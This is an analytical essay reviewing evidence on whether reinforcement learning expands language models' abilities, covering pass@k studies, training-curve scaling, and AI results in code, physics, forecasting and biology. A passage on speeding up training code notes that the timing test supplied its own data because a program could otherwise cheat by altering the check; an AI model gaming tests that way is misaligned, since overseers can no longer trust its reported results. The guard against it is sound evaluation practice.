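On ordinary benchmarks, a strong base model already solves most problems at large *k*, which leaves little room to observe any expansion from reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built tasks that gave the base model no starting point. One is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language to describe the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either.

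In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts each. If this result covers all 100 test puzzles, the model's average chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because every attempt failed and earned the same reward.

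Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding the model for the share of each puzzle's test tapes that its factory sorted correctly. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, still solving almost no puzzles completely. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for another 450 steps, or about 345,000 attempts. It then rose sharply, and the model ended up solving every test puzzle.

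This is the clearest case of expansion in a language model so far, although the budget of 128 attempts is small. It also depended on partial credit supplied by the researchers, and even partial credit didn't work on a harder family of puzzles. Training on easier puzzles first was an alternative, but only if they resembled the target puzzles. Practice at recognising colour patterns helped, while equally hard practice at treating colours as binary numbers did not.

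Few open problems in mathematics allow this kind of partial credit. A proof checker can confirm that some steps are valid, but valid steps may not bring the proof any closer to completion.

Similar expansion has appeared in ordinary mathematics training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total score. These gains are weak evidence on their own, because an unchanged model would also solve a few of the problems on a second run. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised the model's overall score at *k* = 256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems lowered it. The narrowing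 that Yue and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that training on a carefully ordered series of problems can move a model past its base model's limit at large *k*.

### Combining skills

Reinforcement learning can give a model a new ability by teaching it to combine skills it already has. A model may be able to do *f* and *g* separately but almost never *f* after *g*, and if it learns to chain them, it can solve problems it couldn't before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this happens and that the result is a new skill. Their test, described in a post of the same title, is to predict what a series of functions does to a string of letters. If *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats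 its last letter, then *f*(*g*("cat")) is "ttac". They trained the model on chains of up to two functions, and the data they released on Hugging Face include test problems at level eight.

Other experiments agree that models can learn to combine skills, but not that they always do:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tasks, trained models often scored above 69% on each of two skills and still mostly failed on problems that needed both.
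- Sun and colleagues, some of whom had also built *OMEGA*, got a better result with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After training on single features, such as gravity or a moving box, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them. Before training it had solved almost none.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game in which the player might have to make 22 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example as (7 − 3) × 5 + 2. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and arrangements of operations they hadn't met.
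- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one was an input to the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%, compared with training on the original, separate problems.

The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on whether the model has already seen steps combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if the model had seen some chains of two in its earlier training. A model that knew the individual steps but had never seen them joined did not improve. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' claim. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement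 learning alone left accuracy below 3%, but after initial training on worked combinations had raised accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning added another ten percentage points.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends that developers train models on whole tasks. This also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills carries over much less well to whole tasks.

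None of this requires the model to invent a skill, but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts the combinations as new abilities because the base model lacked the complete line of reasoning. That seems fair, since a proof is also a combination of steps that mathematicians already accept. But combining skills has limits. In the ball simulations, Sun and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near zero for starting positions that make the ball repeat the same path forever, which a model has to recognise as a different kind of problem.

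### Random play contains every winning game

Taken literally, the pass@k test would absurdly count all of AlphaZero's training as elicitation. AlphaZero's "base model" was a network with random weights. Given enough games, a player who chooses legal moves at random will play every possible sequence of moves, including every game that AlphaZero won. At a large enough *k*, random play therefore passes the test against any opponent who can be beaten.

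"Large enough" is doing a lot of work here. In a game of 200 moves with about 250 choices at each turn, a random player would reproduce the winner's 100 moves about once in

250^100 ≈ 10^240

games. Many other sequences would also win, so the true odds against a strong opponent are somewhat better, but still hopeless.

A base language model likewise gives every possible text a probability above zero, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Both sides know this. Yue and colleagues mention that random text would eventually contain the right solution, but say that success matters only within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Wu and colleagues count a question as within a model's reach only if the model's chance of answering it correctly is above a stated threshold.

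A usable criterion is that training has expanded what a model can do if the base model fails with the most compute anyone could realistically use on the problem, and the trained model succeeds with a small part of that compute. AlphaZero easily meets this criterion, but ProRL's graph colouring result does not, because 2,048 attempts by a small model take little compute. The Manufactoria result would meet it if the limit were 128 attempts, but somebody could easily give the 4-billion-parameter base model 100,000 attempts at each puzzle, and it might then solve a few.

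The base model's failures still can't rule out a small chance of success. Even 16,384 failures in a row, the most in any of these experiments, are consistent with a success rate of about one in 5,500.

The budget should be measured in computing time or money, because reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, so each attempt by a trained model often takes more computing. Brown argues more generally in *RL for LLMs*, his 2026 lecture slides, that "Score vs Compute/Time is the right way to eval". He also expects that something costing a million dollars today might cost $100 a year later. If so, a result that counts as expansion one year may look like elicitation the next, once people can afford enough attempts with the old base model. It is awkward for a definition to shift with prices, but what is out of reach in practice does depend on cost.

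### Where the dispute stood in November 2026

Two papers from 2026 support the sceptical side. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that, without some outside source of exploration, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model produces what it could already produce. It suggests sharpening the model's outputs on easy problems and encouraging variety on problems at the edge of its ability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* goes further and claims in its subtitle that every gain at *k* = 1 comes with a loss at larger *k*. That is too strong as a statement about benchmark averages, because in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, most of the training algorithms more than doubled the first-attempt score on one benchmark and also slightly raised the score at *k* = 256.

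On the evidence so far, reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, and long training tends to narrow the range of problems the model can solve. It can expand that range when the model has a route to its first success, such as partial credit, suitable easier problems or a few examples of how to combine skills. For instance, the small model that Bailey and colleagues trained in Lean solved difficult problems with the help of easier related ones. Sceptics are therefore right about the most common recipe, but the limit does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

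It is unclear how well these results apply to the strongest systems. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. The tasks are puzzles, school contests and university exercises. Companies may train for far longer, with better problems and more partial credit, so their models could learn to reach more answers that their base models could not. Or their base models may already be so good that reinforcement learning has less to add. We can't tell which from experiments on small models.

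### Why outsiders can't test the models behind the 2026 proofs

To apply the test to the October release, for example, researchers would need the model that produced it and the version of that model from before reinforcement learning. OpenAI has released neither. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Levent Alpöge hasn't said which version of Claude he used. AI companies generally sell access to finished models and don't release earlier versions from training.

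Comparing two public models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models may also differ in size and training text, and outsiders can't vary these one at a time. When Huang got GPT-5.5 Pro to disprove the sum-product conjecture, he showed that an existing model could do it, but not whether reinforcement learning was the reason. Researchers use open models such as Qwen because they come with their base versions, but those models didn't produce the famous proofs.

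A company could run the test itself, but it would have to make the comparison fair. A raw base model may stop after a page, ignore the instructions or fail to use Lean correctly, and we would learn little about its mathematical ability from a thousand such failures. The better control is a base model that has learned from a modest number of examples to write long proofs and use the same tools, but has had no reinforcement learning. It would get the same problems and checker, and a much larger budget than the finished model needed. It also has to be a version from before the proofs appeared, since any later one may have been trained on them.

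## What shape of training curve would show open-ended improvement

The pass@k experiments mostly compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can also test the model throughout training and plot its score against the computing power, or compute, used so far. They normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right means ten times as much compute. The line can rise because the model is getting more reliable at what it could already do, so a line that is still rising when the run ends doesn't establish that more compute would take it higher, as people who expect a leap tend to infer. Sceptics tend to infer from a flattening line that the model is close to the limit of what it learned from human text, but the line can also flatten because the test has become too easy.

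### ScaleRL and its fitted ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying such curves. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and held back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and its average success rate gave one point on the curve. They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to these points:

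R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B describes how steeply the success rate rises. With B = 2, roughly the value for their best recipe, the model has made 10% of that gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid.

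Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 hours, predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. This is a good prediction, though it covered only one doubling of compute. The choice of formula mattered a great deal. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to the first stage of training on text, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, and 0.74 when they left out some early points.

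| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 when tested alone | no consistent effect |
| Rule for turning rewards into changes to the network | large rise when tested alone | somewhat faster |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | higher | slower at first |
| More problems per training step | higher | slower at first |
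| Larger model | much higher | beat the small model's score with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating answers without pausing for each update | about the same | much faster |
| Details of averaging and rescaling rewards | little change | small differences |

More precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling with the same model and problems, so the base model alone doesn't determine it. But when Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even changing the arithmetic or the reward rule made little difference to the ceiling. A sceptic can reasonably take this as a sign that good recipes converge on a limit set by the model and its practice problems.

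### Turning accuracy into rating points

No model can score above 100%, so any curve of accuracy must eventually flatten, however fast the model is improving. The Elo formula offers a way round this. A player who scores *p* on average against an opponent has a rating

400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

points above that opponent's. If we treat the whole test as the opponent, the same formula turns accuracy into points. Going from 50% to 75% is then worth about 191 points, while going from 99% to 99.9% is worth about 402, because the model's error rate has fallen tenfold.

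Suppose a model starts at 50% and gains 120 points each time its training compute grows tenfold:

| Compute | Points | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | |
| 10 | 120 | 66.6% | 16.6 |
| 100 | 240 | 79.9% | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 88.8% | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 480 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 96.9% | 2.9 |

On a graph of accuracy, this model's progress would seem to be running out, even though the model improves by the same amount at every step on the other measure.

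The ScaleRL formula behaves the same way if the starting rate is 0 and the ceiling is 1. It then simplifies to p/(1 − p) = (C / C_mid)^B, so the rating is 400 · B · log₁₀(C / C_mid), which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. An S-shaped curve is therefore evidence of a limit only if it levels off well below 100%, as ScaleRL's does. Its ceiling of 0.645 corresponds to about 104 points, and if the fit is right, no amount of compute would take the model past that. The plateau could come from the base model, the reused problems, the cap on answer length, or errors in the test's answer key.

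Converting accuracy to points is unreliable near 100%, where the result depends on a few questions. A model with a true accuracy of 99% gets all 30 problems on an AIME benchmark right about 74% of the time, so a perfect score can't reliably distinguish it from a model at 99.9%. The mix of difficulty also matters. If half the problems are trivial and the rest are far too hard, a model can stay at 50%, or 0 points, while improving a lot on problems of intermediate difficulty. And a model that goes from 99% to 99.9% on school algebra gains 402 points without getting any closer to proving a new theorem, so the test has to keep getting harder.

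### What the curve looked like in board games

AlphaZero's ratings came from games against other programs, so they weren't capped at 100%. DeepMind published few training runs, but Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). They played Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

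The best rating for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, then leveled off at perfect play. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones points out that the same result occurs in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones calls this a coincidence until somebody finds the same pattern in other games.

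The improvement in these results was smooth, with no sudden jump that might mark the discovery of a key idea. A language model's leap in mathematics might therefore look like an ordinary line. Each network's own curve levelled off, often well short of perfect play, and the overall line kept rising only because larger networks overtook smaller ones. A plateau in a single run therefore doesn't show that the method has reached its limit.

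ScaleRL's higher ceiling with a larger model fits this pattern but is harder to interpret, because a larger language model has usually learned more from human text before reinforcement learning begins. That knowledge may account for some of the higher ceiling. Jones's networks all started from random play, so the larger ones had no such head start.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between compute and Elo in Connect Four and Pentago. Programs that mostly play each other could get inflated ratings, so *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) recalculates the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents, using opponents built on programs that solve the game. The recalculated ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as the original ones.

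### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute the model used to think about its answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares their slopes. Using 100 times more compute for thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much, so he estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 roughly matches this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

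In rating points, o1 gained about 240 from the extra training and 480 from the extra thinking, so the cap at 100% doesn't explain why the training line is shallower. The longer chart shows a gain of about 130 points for each tenfold increase in training, slightly more than the 120 in the o1 chart, so reinforcement learning had not clearly reached a limit on this test, though each gain took a large increase in training. These figures can't be compared directly with the 500 points per tenfold increase in Hex, because beating an opponent and passing a contest paper are different tasks.

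Ord also separates what training adds directly from what it adds by making longer thinking useful. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, which answers without extended reasoning, with the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which he thinks Anthropic probably built from it. With the same number of tokens, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Users pay for those extra tokens every time, while the company pays for training once.

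He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match the step from one early GPT model to the next, for which OpenAI used about 100 times more compute to train on text. Citing Jones and a study by Epoch AI, he equates this step with 1,000 times more thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking for the same improvement, he arrives at 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

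Jones's own figure is lower. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, so a hundred times more training would replace about 225 (15²) times more search. Squaring 225 gives roughly 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, which is a twentieth of Ord's estimate but still enormous.

Early gains were cheap because companies began with so little reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the training on text, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord thinks xAI reached about this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended.

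### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied that the data is too thin for such a strong conclusion, because Ord reads slopes off a handful of points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. The later version of Ord's paper includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative figures, which support his reading of the axis. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method, GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1's training.

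Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but expects the cost to fall quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. That December, another OpenAI model reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. This weakens Ord's economic argument more than his argument about ability, since cheaper thinking doesn't mean that training is adding more ability.

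A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How well does RL scale* made a more basic objection, that performance also levels off as thinking time increases, and that reinforcement learning is meant to raise that plateau. If Ord's exchange rate held everywhere, Grok 4 without reinforcement learning should match the finished model when given 100 times more thinking, and the commenter doubted that it would. Ord replied that he had already counted the ability to use longer reasoning as a benefit of training, but that developers still have to pay for the reasoning. The two positions are closer than they first appear, but the commenter is right that an exchange rate measured on the rising part of a curve is weak evidence of where the curve levels off.

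Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, found a gap in the explanation. Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information each reward carries, but a constant inefficiency only shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic axis. The line gets shallower only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

Longer answers could explain the shallow slope. According to Ord, the answers of DeepSeek's model R1 grew steadily during training from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, *n*, total compute grows like *n*². A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps. If ability rises with log *n*, it rises only half as fast with the logarithm of compute. On this explanation, the slope is shallow because each step takes more compute than the last, not because of a limit on what the model can learn.

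### Which curve would favour which forecast

A curve has to meet four conditions before it can separate the two forecasts.

| What to plot | What would favour a leap | What would favour sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in points, without a cap | similar gains from each tenfold increase in compute | gains that die out while many solvable problems remain |
| New problems, including harder ones | gains carry over to them | gains stay with problems like those in training |
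| A fixed length of thinking | the score keeps rising | most of the rise disappears |
| The base model's limit, as a horizontal line | the trained model's first-attempt score passes the line | the score approaches the line and stops |

The horizontal line is the share of problems that the base model can solve in any feasible number of attempts. Without it, even a steep curve doesn't show whether training has taken the model beyond what the base model could already solve. At the end of the training run by Yue and colleagues, for example, the first-attempt score could have more than doubled again before it reached what the base model could solve in 256 attempts. ScaleRL's graphs plot the average success of single attempts, so they don't show this either. AlphaZero's curve didn't need such a line because it started from random play.

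Fixing the length of thinking is a fair way to test AlphaZero, since Jones gave every network the same amount of search when rating it. It may be unfair for language models, because keeping a long argument on track is itself an ability, and a short limit would hide it. Researchers could instead draw a separate training curve for each of several lengths of thinking. If the curves for the longest lengths keep rising, even where further thinking had stopped helping earlier versions of the model, then training has raised the limit of what the model can achieve by thinking longer.

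Even a curve that met all four conditions wouldn't show that a model had overtaken people unless the best human experts were scored on the same scale.

### Scaling data from 2026

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closest to a direct comparison with AlphaZero because they used chess. They trained language models of up to a billion parameters to predict moves in human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

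More reinforcement learning kept raising the first-attempt score. But a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning depended largely on how well it had learned to predict human games, and models trained on more games also improved faster. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models' curves stayed nearly flat, and more training on human games often helped more than further reinforcement learning. These results fit the sceptics' forecast. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, though it reinforced wrong moves too. Shen and colleagues weren't trying to build the strongest chess program, so their results don't show that imitating people first prevents a leap. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning also grew with total training compute, rising from 5% to 32% for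 the smallest model in that comparison.

They fitted a straight line to these runs rather than estimating ceilings, since most of the runs stopped long before levelling off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason for similar caution. In their simplified model of training, a sigmoid, which has a ceiling, and a straight line, which has none, can both approximate the same stretch of progress. When they used such fits to predict later scores of real models, the accuracy depended on the training problems and the test. So a good fit to the early part of a run can't show whether there is a ceiling.

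Two other papers are more useful for planning than for deciding between the forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings change predictably with compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a better benchmark score may come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in how researchers measured performance.

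### What the laboratories have not released

The companies with the largest training runs have published the least about them. Ord knew of reinforcement learning curves from OpenAI only for the AIME benchmark, and he found that other leading companies often treat theirs as confidential. He guessed from GPT-5's scores that OpenAI had used about ten times more reinforcement learning for it than for o3, so that guess isn't independent evidence for his exchange rate.

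A company could publish the necessary curves without revealing its total compute by setting the compute at the first point to 1 and giving every later point as a multiple of it. It would also have to publish the length of the answers at each point and the base model's success rate over many attempts at the same problems.

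## Does the improvement extend beyond mathematics

The published training curves mostly come from mathematics, and so do most of the claimed discoveries. AlphaZero succeeded in three games with one method, but it never had to learn from results that were slow or expensive to get, or open to dispute. Language models are already broader in one way, since the same model can write programs, proofs and essays, while DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. It is less clear that they surpass the best humans in fields where checking an answer takes months or depends on taste.

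### Programs and training code

A computer can check a program almost as easily as a proof. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

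Anthropic calls this speed-up superhuman, but it compares the model with what one person can do in a working day, and we don't know what that person could do in a month. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

A public race to train a small language model quickly, one of the series that METR examined, starts from much better code. Between June 2024 and August 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to just under three. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (*Progress over Points*, 2025) then had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite the fastest program in a cycle like AlphaEvolve's. After about 900 attempts, the time had fallen 1.4%, from 175.2 seconds to 172.68, mainly because the new program stored some of the network's numbers less precisely. This was a normal-sized step, since the previous record had cut 1.5 seconds. The experiment used a 2025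 model, but METR found that AI still accounted for only a small share of the race's progress by August 2026.

Models can speed up unpolished code enormously, which saves experts a lot of time, but there is no public evidence of a comparable gain on code that experts have already polished. Jin and colleagues had their timing test supply its own data and error formula, because a program could otherwise have cheated by changing them.

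Tests also miss some of what makes code good, such as whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026. Meanwhile, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one month Claude made over 800 fixes that, by an engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. Claude's large lead over Anthropic's engineers is therefore in speed, which can be timed, while colleagues judge its code to be about as readable as theirs.

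### Theoretical physics

Physicists can check a calculation with more calculation, but they need experiments to learn whether a theory describes our universe. They predict how particles scatter by adding up a series of corrections, each with one more "loop" than the last and much harder to calculate. In June 2026, one physicist proposed a nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover" of the field, and by September Anthropic's staff had done it with Claude.

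Von Hippel (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists* and earlier blog posts, puts the cost of the calculation at about $1,000. He is a former physicist who had publicised the challenge, and Anthropic paid him to write about the result. He had expected the calculation to need a new technique, but a known method, developed over several papers, was enough. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The calculation was difficult expert work done cheaply, and von Hippel says it is little evidence of whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

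Particle physicist Matt Strassler reviewed the autumn's claims in a 30 October post on *Of Particular Significance*. He writes that AI is transforming his field but that media reports almost always wildly overstate what it has done. In the full post, carried by Planet Musings, he says that even a correct proof that Yang–Mills theory exists would get only "a raised eyebrow" from most experts, because experiments have already convinced them that it does.

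Two other results he describes might matter more to working physicists. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, a visitor at OpenAI, used Astra to look for a way to put theories like the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, on a grid of points in space and time. Nobody has been able to simulate such theories on a computer, and a grid version might make that possible. Craig isn't known as a specialist in grid methods, so the model may have given him expertise he lacked. But the paper is over 100 pages long, and other physicists had not yet worked through it.

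Matt Schwartz of Harvard used Claude to solve new classes of integrals important in particle physics. He then had AI look for the same integrals in other sciences, which led to dozens of projects with experts in those fields. Strassler thinks this would have been impossible before mid-2026. This work is the best example here of breadth leading to something new, although Schwartz chose the direction and worked with specialists.

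### Forecasting

Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but one event says little about the forecaster. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 and one who says 60% will average 0.22. Luck on each question is much larger than this difference. It takes about 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its typical chance error. A proof assistant, by comparison, needs to check a correct proof only once.

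In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which had hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about the next four months. The winning bot's developer spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

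A more direct comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them in July. The institute says its data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but its objection is sound.

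It also suggests that the best systems may partly copy prediction markets, whose prices combine many people's estimates. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price on some questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. So neither language models nor superforecasters have clearly improved on the market.

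In Metaculus's own comparisons, professional forecasters scored higher than bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though one of those leads could have been chance. Good Judgment quotes Metaculus as saying that its professionals have led every quarterly competition "by a large margin", though these competitions use only short-term questions.

AI's advantage in speed and cost is much clearer. Superforecasters can charge over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with a rival company, describes speed and capacity as AI's main advantage. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

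Developers can also have a bot forecast past events repeatedly, wiping its memory each time. This gives them quick feedback on events that unfold slowly, but they risk leaking information about the outcome to the bot.

Decision-makers often want to know what a policy would cause, but the feedback on those predictions is worse. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody sees what crime would have been without the cut. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if another event occurs. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

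### Laboratory biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares it to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence of DNA.

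Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If every agent worked the whole time, they put in about 20,000 hours in total, so the search was quick because the agents worked in parallel.

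Nobody knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, because they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's release. No peer-reviewed journal had published it.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research. He said his team had been sharing its work with the model, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own* (2026).

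This doesn't prove that the agents had access to the Copenhagen work, since they may have found the pattern independently, as two human groups sometimes do. But if Mestre is right that the findings match, people had already reached this result, and Claude's contribution was at most to find it faster. Only experiments can show whether the enzyme matters, and a faster search does little to shorten them.

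### Open-ended AI research

AI research is a useful comparison because many experiments run entirely on computers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open safety problem: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? It scored progress as the share of a gap recovered,

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% in 800 combined hours for roughly $18,000. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the agents worked ten times as many hours as the researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would do with equal effort. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

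Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researchers had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge may have favored Claude's suggestions, but it still usually rated the strong human choices higher.

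*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers, a task closer to ordinary research. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Does skill follow the checker, or are the results late?

| Work | What checks it | Human comparison | What AI added |
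|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | timer and tests | one person's working day; a public race | great speed on rough code, small gains on polished code |
| Readable code | colleagues | Anthropic's engineers | similar quality, much more output |
| Theoretical physics | further calculation, experts, then experiments | another group close behind on nine loops | cheaper calculations; possible new methods, unconfirmed |
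| Forecasting | events, after weeks or months | superforecasters' 2024 forecasts | similar quality, much faster and cheaper |
| Biology | experiments | the Copenhagen group | a faster search |
| Choosing research directions | expert judgment | Anthropic's researchers | usually worse than strong human choices |

The pattern roughly matches sceptics' prediction that reinforcement learning would stall where no program can check the work. Von Hippel similarly says that AI is strong in mathematics because a model can use Lean to check its answers during training, without people having to grade them.

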